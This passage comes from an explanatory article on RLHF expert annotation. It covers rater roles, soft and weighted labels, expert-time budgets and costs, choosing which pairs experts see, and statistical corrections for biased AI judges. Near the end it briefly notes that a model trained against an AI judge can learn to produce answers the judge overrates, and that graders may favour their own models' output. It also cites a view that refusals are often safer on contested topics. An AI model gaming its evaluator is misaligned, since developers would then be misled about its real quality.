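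The reward models also may not match real schools of thought. Suppose half of a panel prefers the warmer answer on one pair, and half prefers the answer with a disclaimer on another. The vote shares don't show whether the same people made both choices. An organiser who knows the experts' identities and stated approaches can train one reward model per school, but each model would then learn from fewer labels. If only one of three psychiatrists insists on explicit disclosure, that school's model would learn that person's habits along with the principle.

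### What the experts are there to do

Choosing among these methods requires deciding why anyone should follow the experts' judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers disagree with a label, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Raters supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes. Whether a medication dose is correct is a factual question of this kind.
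- **Authority.** Raters have a right to decide, typically because they represent the people affected. Their decision counts even if nobody can show that it is correct.

Performance weights suit evidence about facts, because someone who does well on relevant seed questions has probably supplied better evidence, and outvoting a less accurate colleague does not wrong them. In the extension role, a score could only measure how well a rater imitates the designers. Evidence about a community's beliefs should come from a representative sample, so giving the best-informed people more weight would distort the result.

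Performance weights are hardest to justify when raters have authority. Knowing more about drug doses does not entitle a physician to more say in how much distress is acceptable. Coyne would also object to giving a panel of ten specialists this authority, since nobody chose them to represent patients. Physicians may know from experience how patients react to bad news, but then they are again supplying evidence, which the organiser could check by asking patients.

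Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into parts and treating each according to its role. The Accutane answers show how this could work. The performance-weighted pool gave a 94% chance that more than 4.8% of the people asking are pregnant, in which case Llama's answer is better by Adams's and Chen's trade-off. It gives only about a 22% chance that the share exceeds 16.7%, as Baker's trade-off requires. If the three trade-offs count equally, the soft label for Llama's answer is

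(0.94 + 0.94 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.70

If the performance weights also applied to the trade-offs, the label would rise to 0.81. Baker's view of how to treat worried patients would then count for less because Baker scored lower on seed questions about quantities. As with any average, the organiser should store the parts along with the 0.70.

### One answer from a divided panel

The main argument for preserving disagreement is that a single winner can hide other good answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether responses to local questions were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each question. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two responses had majority support. One question with more than one good answer is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was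 formed.

Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce two or more majority-supported responses about 80% of the time, close to the 79% observed. The observed figure therefore shows that people found most responses acceptable, but not that they held distinct cultural views. Two acceptable responses can also differ in quality, and a preference label records that difference.

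Lin and colleagues argue that a model should represent a range of expert views instead of imitating one expert. Some of the differences between experts may be temporary. When their experts rescored business proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though none moved by more than a point. All the published percentages are multiples of 12.5, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

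A deployed model must still respond when experts disagree. A patient who asks whether to stop taking a drug today needs advice, and a survey of cardiologists' opinions may not help. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of models that disagree. The system can present several views or merge them into one answer, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice may be fine for writing stories but would be indefensible for recommending drug doses. They acknowledge that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on contested topics, although too many refusals make a system less useful.

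When physicians disagree over two medical answers, it is often better to write a third. If they split because one answer suits pregnant patients and the other suits everyone else, the new answer can include a question about pregnancy or cover both cases. When no such answer exists, someone has to choose between the two. Coyne regards majority rule as a reasonable starting point for settling disputes over values, particularly when the minority on one vote can win others. A school of thought whose members make up 30% of the panel and always vote together may never win, so the organiser should check for this. Even if the model gives only the majority's answer, the developer can change that decision later if the individual votes are kept.

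### Checking the trained model

The most direct check is to have experts compare the trained model's answers with those of the model it replaces, without knowing which is which. Some of these experts should be people who supplied no training labels, because a model can learn the habits of those who did. The comparisons take a lot of the experts' scarce time. If experts prefer the new model 60% of the time, it takes about 195 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 780.

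The organiser can also test whether the reward model predicts new expert votes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) divides the MultiPref pairs used for such a test into those with unanimous votes, those with a dissenting minority, and those where a tie was the most common vote. Accuracy is a sensible measure for unanimous pairs, but for divided pairs it is better to compare the predicted probability with the share of votes. Even a perfect prediction will show some error, because a handful of experts gives only a rough estimate of the true split. With four voters per pair and a true split of 70/30, the average squared error of a perfect prediction is 0.05.

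Measuring accuracy separately for each group of experts can reveal a problem that the average hides. Suppose 70% of the panel belongs to one school. A reward model that matches 90% of that school's choices and 40% of the other's has an overall accuracy of 75%, the same as one that matches 75% of each school's choices. Accuracy can also vary widely between individual experts. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model separately on each of nine experts, it reproduced between 22% and 46% of the expert's held-out scores. When they edited the model directly instead, average accuracy was 36% on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness.

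Measuring how often the trained model agrees with experts can't reveal a mistake they all share, so the organiser should also test it on cases with independently verified outcomes, like those used for seed questions. The chat benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used don't show whether reliability weighting makes a model more accurate in a specialised field. A developer could find out by training copies of one model on majority, soft and weighted labels from the same panel, then testing each copy on the same verified cases. If the copy trained on weighted labels wins more comparisons but diagnoses no more accurately than the others, it may only have learned to write in a way that experts like.

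## Paying for expert time and making it go further

Specialists who judge AI outputs are usually paid by the hour, at rates that vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates different platforms advertised on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, one platform offered $24 an hour and another offered $300. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

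The time per comparison varies even more than the hourly rate. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by other professionals, which often meant opening spreadsheets, slide decks or drawings. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert new to a task needed 109 minutes, which the researchers priced at $86 using median wages, though they note that people this experienced probably cost more. At $400 an hour, 109 minutes costs $727. The lawyers who compared shorter legal answers took about two minutes, which would cost $13 at the same rate.

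To evaluate one model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. At an hour each, that is nearly a year of full-time work.

Formal elicitations in risk analysis also take a lot of time per question. Hanea and Nane describe workshops of a day or more that cover up to 35 target questions. If ten experts attend for eight hours, each target question takes at least 2.3 expert-hours. At $170 an hour, the experts' time would cost $13,600, not counting the organiser's work.

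### Fixed costs and the cost of each label

An organiser pays some costs once per panel and others for every label:

total hours = F + (E × S × t) + (P × V × t)

F is the time spent on recruiting, writing seed questions and setting up the rounds. E is the number of experts, S is the number of seed questions each expert answers, and t is the time per comparison. P is the number of pairs to label, and V is the number of experts who judge each pair.

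Recruiting can take a large part of F. For GDPval, applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten were selected to write tasks. At that rate, finding five experts means considering more than 50 applicants, which takes over 25 hours at half an hour each.

Writing the instructions can take even longer. In the tutoring project described by He and colleagues, two experts met weekly for six months to develop their codebook, which defines each category.

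Delphi rounds have a fixed cost and also add to the cost of each label. If five experts each spend 15 minutes reading the others' reasons and revising their answers, one round adds 1.25 hours of expert time per pair. Running rounds only on pairs where the first answers conflict avoids much of that time.

### A budget of 200 hours

Suppose an organiser has 200 hours of expert time and a panel of five, and each comparison takes an hour. If every expert answers 20 seed questions, that takes 100 hours. The other 100 hours are enough for one label on each of 100 pairs, or three labels on each of 33.

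If each expert is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

To compare these options, the organiser has to weigh many unreliable labels against fewer reliable ones. Suppose the better answer is the more cautious one in 60% of pairs. Experts who are right 75% of the time will choose the cautious answer in only 55%, so their errors shrink the gap from an even split from 10 percentage points to 5. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many labels. In general, errors multiply the gap by 2q − 1, where q is the experts' accuracy, so one label is worth roughly (2q − 1)² error-free labels.

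| Use of the 200 hours | Pairs labelled | Accuracy | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds, one expert per pair | 200 | 75% | 50 |
| No seeds, three experts per pair | 66 | 84% | 31 |
| 20 seeds each, one expert per pair | 100 | 75% | 25 |
| 20 seeds each, three experts per pair | 33 | 84% | 16 |

By this measure, a reward model learns more from single labels on many pairs than from majority labels on a few. This assumes that training can pool what the pairs have in common and that new pairs are easy to produce, which is usually true because a model writes them. Repeated labels are still better when a particular pair matters, such as one that will be part of a test. Repeated labels also show how much the experts disagree.

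### When the seeds pay for themselves

The seeds take half the budget, so they must at least double the value of each remaining label. That would require raising the accuracy of single labels from 75% to 85%.

Weighting the votes of a full panel is unlikely to achieve this. In the panel with one expert who is right 95% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time, all five can judge 40 pairs if no seeds are used. A simple majority is right on 90.3% of them, which makes the 40 labels worth 26 error-free ones. With seeds, all five can judge only 20 pairs. The best possible weights raise accuracy to 95.4%, but those 20 labels are worth only 16 error-free ones.

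The seeds save more if the organiser uses them to decide who reads the pairs. The table below shows what happens if the top scorer on the seeds labels all the remaining pairs alone. The five-project column assumes 200 hours per project and one set of seeds for all five.

| Panel | One project, one hour per comparison | Five projects, one hour per comparison | One project, two minutes per comparison |
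|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these panels, no seeds | 50 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Seeds, all five experts 75% accurate | 25 | 225 | 1,475 |
| Seeds, accuracies of 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 65% | 40 | 360 | 2,350 |
| Seeds, one expert at 95% and four at 70% | 78 | 700 | 4,600 |

The numbers count equivalent error-free labels, and they allow for mistakes in choosing the expert. In the panel with evenly spread accuracies, the 85% expert gets the top score only 53% of the time. The 95% expert gets the top score 95% of the time.

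With hour-long comparisons and a single project, seeds are worthwhile only if one expert is outstanding. Even that gain disappears if two more specialists each spend an hour reviewing every seed. The reviews take 40 hours, leaving 60 for labels, and the total falls from 78 to 47.

At two minutes per comparison, 20 seeds for each of five experts take only 3.3 hours in total, so raising accuracy from 75% to 75.2% is enough to justify them. The organiser could even use the 290 seeds per expert needed to tell 80% accuracy from 70%, which would take 48 hours in total.

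Reusing the panel helps almost as much. When the panelists' accuracies are evenly spread, the seeds cost more than they return on one project but more than recover that cost by the end of the second. This holds only if the later projects need the same skill.

A single expert may not have 100 hours to spare, and the model will learn that person's habits and blind spots. The calculation also doesn't apply to disagreements over values.

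### Stopping early and choosing the pairs

The organiser can save time without seeds by asking experts one after another and stopping once three of five agree, since the other two can't change the majority. If each expert is right 75% of the time, this takes an average of 3.8 readings instead of five, about a quarter fewer, and produces exactly the same labels.

Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, go further by predicting the votes nobody has collected. Their example is a hospital with five radiologists and a program that classifies X-rays. Their method has four steps:

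1. The program gives a probability for each possible classification of the image.
2. A statistical model combines these probabilities with what it has learned about how the experts' votes relate to the program's and to one another's.
3. It simulates the missing votes many times and estimates how much each further vote would reduce the uncertainty about the majority.
4. The hospital asks the most informative expert, or stops if the majority is already clear enough.

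If two radiologists nearly always agree, the second one's vote adds little, so the method tends to select someone else. On four sets of images, two of them medical, it needed fewer votes than the alternatives to predict the panel's decision. But it treats that decision as the truth, so it can't correct the panel's mistakes.

AI judges can also help choose which pairs experts see. He and colleagues had six language models from different companies sort 6,595 tutoring messages, then sent experts some of the cases where the models disagreed. They measured disagreement with a formula called normalised vote entropy:

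D = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a category, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different category. With six models and only two options, D can't exceed 0.39, so an organiser whose labels are choices between A and B should leave out the division by log₂ n. A three-to-three split then scores 1, and a five-to-one split scores 0.65.

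In the most successful version, the experts labelled the disputed messages and explained their reasons, and a language model used the labels and reasons to revise an early codebook. Models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time when they followed the revised codebook, compared with 57.8% when they followed the codebook that had taken six months. The revision took only a few more hours of expert time. Two automatic methods that used no expert input did worse than the unrevised codebook. The task was sorting messages rather than comparing answers, but written reasons from a few disputed comparisons could improve an AI judge's instructions in the same way.

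A numerical example shows why disputed pairs are a good use of experts' time. Suppose AI judges compare 1,000 pairs. They agree on 800 and are right about 90% of those, but their majority is no better than a coin toss on the other 200. The organiser has 200 hours of experts who are right 75% of the time:

| Pairs the experts judge | Wrong labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| 200 chosen at random | 194 |
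| The 200 disputed pairs | 130 |

Random pairs make the labels worse because most are undisputed, and there the experts overrule judges who are right more often than they are.

Experts should still see a random sample of undisputed pairs, because AI judges can agree on a wrong answer, as the four models in Afrasyab's study probably did. The organiser should investigate any conflict before changing the label. AI judges may also disagree because two answers are about equally good, which is another reason to let experts answer with a probability.

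### Combining experts with ordinary raters

Ordinary raters are useful when their judgments are related to the experts' and the organiser knows how closely. Suppose experts would approve 60% of a model's answers, and an ordinary rater approves 80% of those and 40% of the rest. An expert would then approve 75% of the answers the rater approves and 33% of those the rater rejects. If three such raters approve an answer, the chance that an expert would too rises to 92% if the raters' errors are independent, but stays close to 75% if all three miss the same mistakes, such as wrong doses.

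Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026), in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, use this kind of relationship in Maven, a method for measuring how well a model performs on yes-or-no tasks. Experts label a few items and ordinary raters label many more. Maven estimates the missing expert labels and uses them to calculate the model's performance measures. The result has less bias than an estimate from ordinary raters alone and less random error than one from the expert labels alone.

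Maven uses the model's ranking of the items rather than its raw scores, so it can handle models with very different score ranges. For example, the ranking is the same whether a model gives the top two items 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.60 and 0.55. Maven's running time also doesn't grow with the number of items.

Meta uses Maven to measure models in its products. For one of them, an earlier abstract of the same paper reports that Maven matched the precision of an experts-only estimate at 42% lower labelling cost. With the same saving, a budget for 200 expert-hours would give the precision of about 345 hours of expert labelling alone. This is a single case, and the saving depends on how much cheaper the ordinary raters are and how well their labels predict the experts' labels.

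CLARA, an older system from the same company, estimates each item's true label together with each reviewer's error rates (Facebook, 2020). It resembles the Dawid-Skene model but also uses the scores that the company's models give to items in each category.

Both systems handle yes-or-no questions, so a comparison of two answers would fit their format. However, Maven's reported saving is for measuring a model's overall performance. It doesn't show that the estimated labels for individual items are good enough to train on.

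### Correcting an AI judge with expert labels

An AI judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but it may consistently favour one model, and more verdicts won't remove that bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to correct such bias with a small sample of human labels.

The simplest, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's bias on pairs that experts have also labelled, then subtracts it:

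corrected win rate = judge's rate on the other pairs − (judge's rate on the shared pairs − experts' rate on the shared pairs)

Suppose the judge prefers a new model to an old one on 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs, the judge prefers the new model 72 times and the experts prefer it 60 times. The judge's bias is 12 points, so the corrected win rate is 58%.

This correction trusts the judge fully apart from its average bias. A tuned version adds a number λ that sets how much influence the judge has:

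corrected win rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other pairs − judge's rate on the shared pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. At 0.5, the corrected rate in the example is 59%. The best λ is higher when the judge's verdicts predict the experts' well.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates instead:

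corrected win rate = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Here p is how often the judge picks the new model overall, q1 is how often it picks the new model when experts do, and q0 is how often it picks the old model when experts do. If q1 and q0 are both 66% and p is 53.2%, the corrected rate is 0.192 / 0.32, or 60%. Dividing by 0.32 roughly triples any error in the numerator, so the method needs a large expert sample when the judge is weak.

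Chen and colleagues' variance formulas show how many expert labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 expert labels used alone. The figures below assume that experts prefer the new model on 60% of pairs, that the judge matches them equally often whichever model they prefer, and that its verdicts are free and unlimited:

| Judge matches experts on | Rogan–Gladen | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
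|---|---|---|---|
| 66% of pairs | 913 | 140 | 90 |
| 80% of pairs | 185 | 83 | 65 |
| 90% of pairs | 59 | 42 | 37 |

A judge that matches experts on 66% of pairs therefore saves at most 10 labels in 100, and the simple correction is worse than not using the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that no standard method can beat the tuned correction on yes-or-no judgments when the samples are large, so saving more labels requires a better judge.

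These corrections improve an average, such as a win rate, but they don't identify which pairs the judge got wrong. For training, the organiser can convert each verdict into a soft label, which is the share of pairs with that verdict on which experts prefer the new model. With the 66% judge, the label is 0.74 when the judge prefers the new model and 0.44 when it doesn't. The 0.44 label carries little information because experts are nearly evenly split on those pairs. With a 90% judge, the labels would be 0.93 and 0.14.

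The shared pairs must be a random sample. If experts see only disputed pairs, the judge will look much worse than it is on the rest, and the correction will be wrong. An organiser who sends experts the disputed pairs therefore needs a separate random sample to measure the judge's bias.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) reports a much larger saving, but on an easier problem. Its method converts a cheap judge's scores into estimates of a more expensive grader's scores, using the expensive grader's scores on 5% of the responses. On 4,961 prompts, it ranked pairs of AI systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. The judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with the conversion, and never without it. The expensive grader was GPT-5, though, and one language model is probably better at predicting another than at predicting a panel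 of specialists.

Landesberg also tested whether the conversion still worked on systems it had not learned from. It did for three of them, but it overrated a system designed to be unhelpful by 0.31 on average. Training a model to score well with an AI judge may cause a similar failure, because the model can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. Experts should therefore check a new random sample after each major round of training.

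### Matching experts' agreement without matching their accuracy

In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues published a GPT-5-based automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. A current model might do better. The researchers don't consider the grader a full replacement for human experts and recommend using experts where possible.

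They calculate agreement by giving each verdict a number, with 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = average of 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

A tie therefore earns half a point against either winner. If experts declare ties on 10% of pairs, a grader that always answers "tie" scores 55%. Agreement is also easier when the model is weak. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the human's work would usually match them. The GPT-5 grader agreed with experts less often when it graded work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output.

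Even a grader that matched the experts' 71% might be much more or less accurate than they are. Leaving ties aside, suppose each expert is right 82% of the time, the figure that fits 71% agreement if their errors are independent. The grader's accuracy then depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the experts:

| Pairs on which the grader and an expert are both wrong | Grader's accuracy with 71% agreement |
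|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 3% (independent errors) | 82% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 18% (every mistake the expert makes) | 53% |

A grader that has learned the experts' preference for long answers will agree with them more often by repeating their mistakes. A grader that is always right will agree with each expert only 82% of the time, because it disagrees whenever the expert is wrong. Individual experts' verdicts are fallible in GDPval too. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work.

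This also limits the methods that correct an AI judge with expert labels, because they treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. If the judge is more accurate than the experts, the correction makes the judge less accurate. The organiser can find out which is more accurate by giving both the same seed questions, although the number of expert hours available again limits the comparison's precision.
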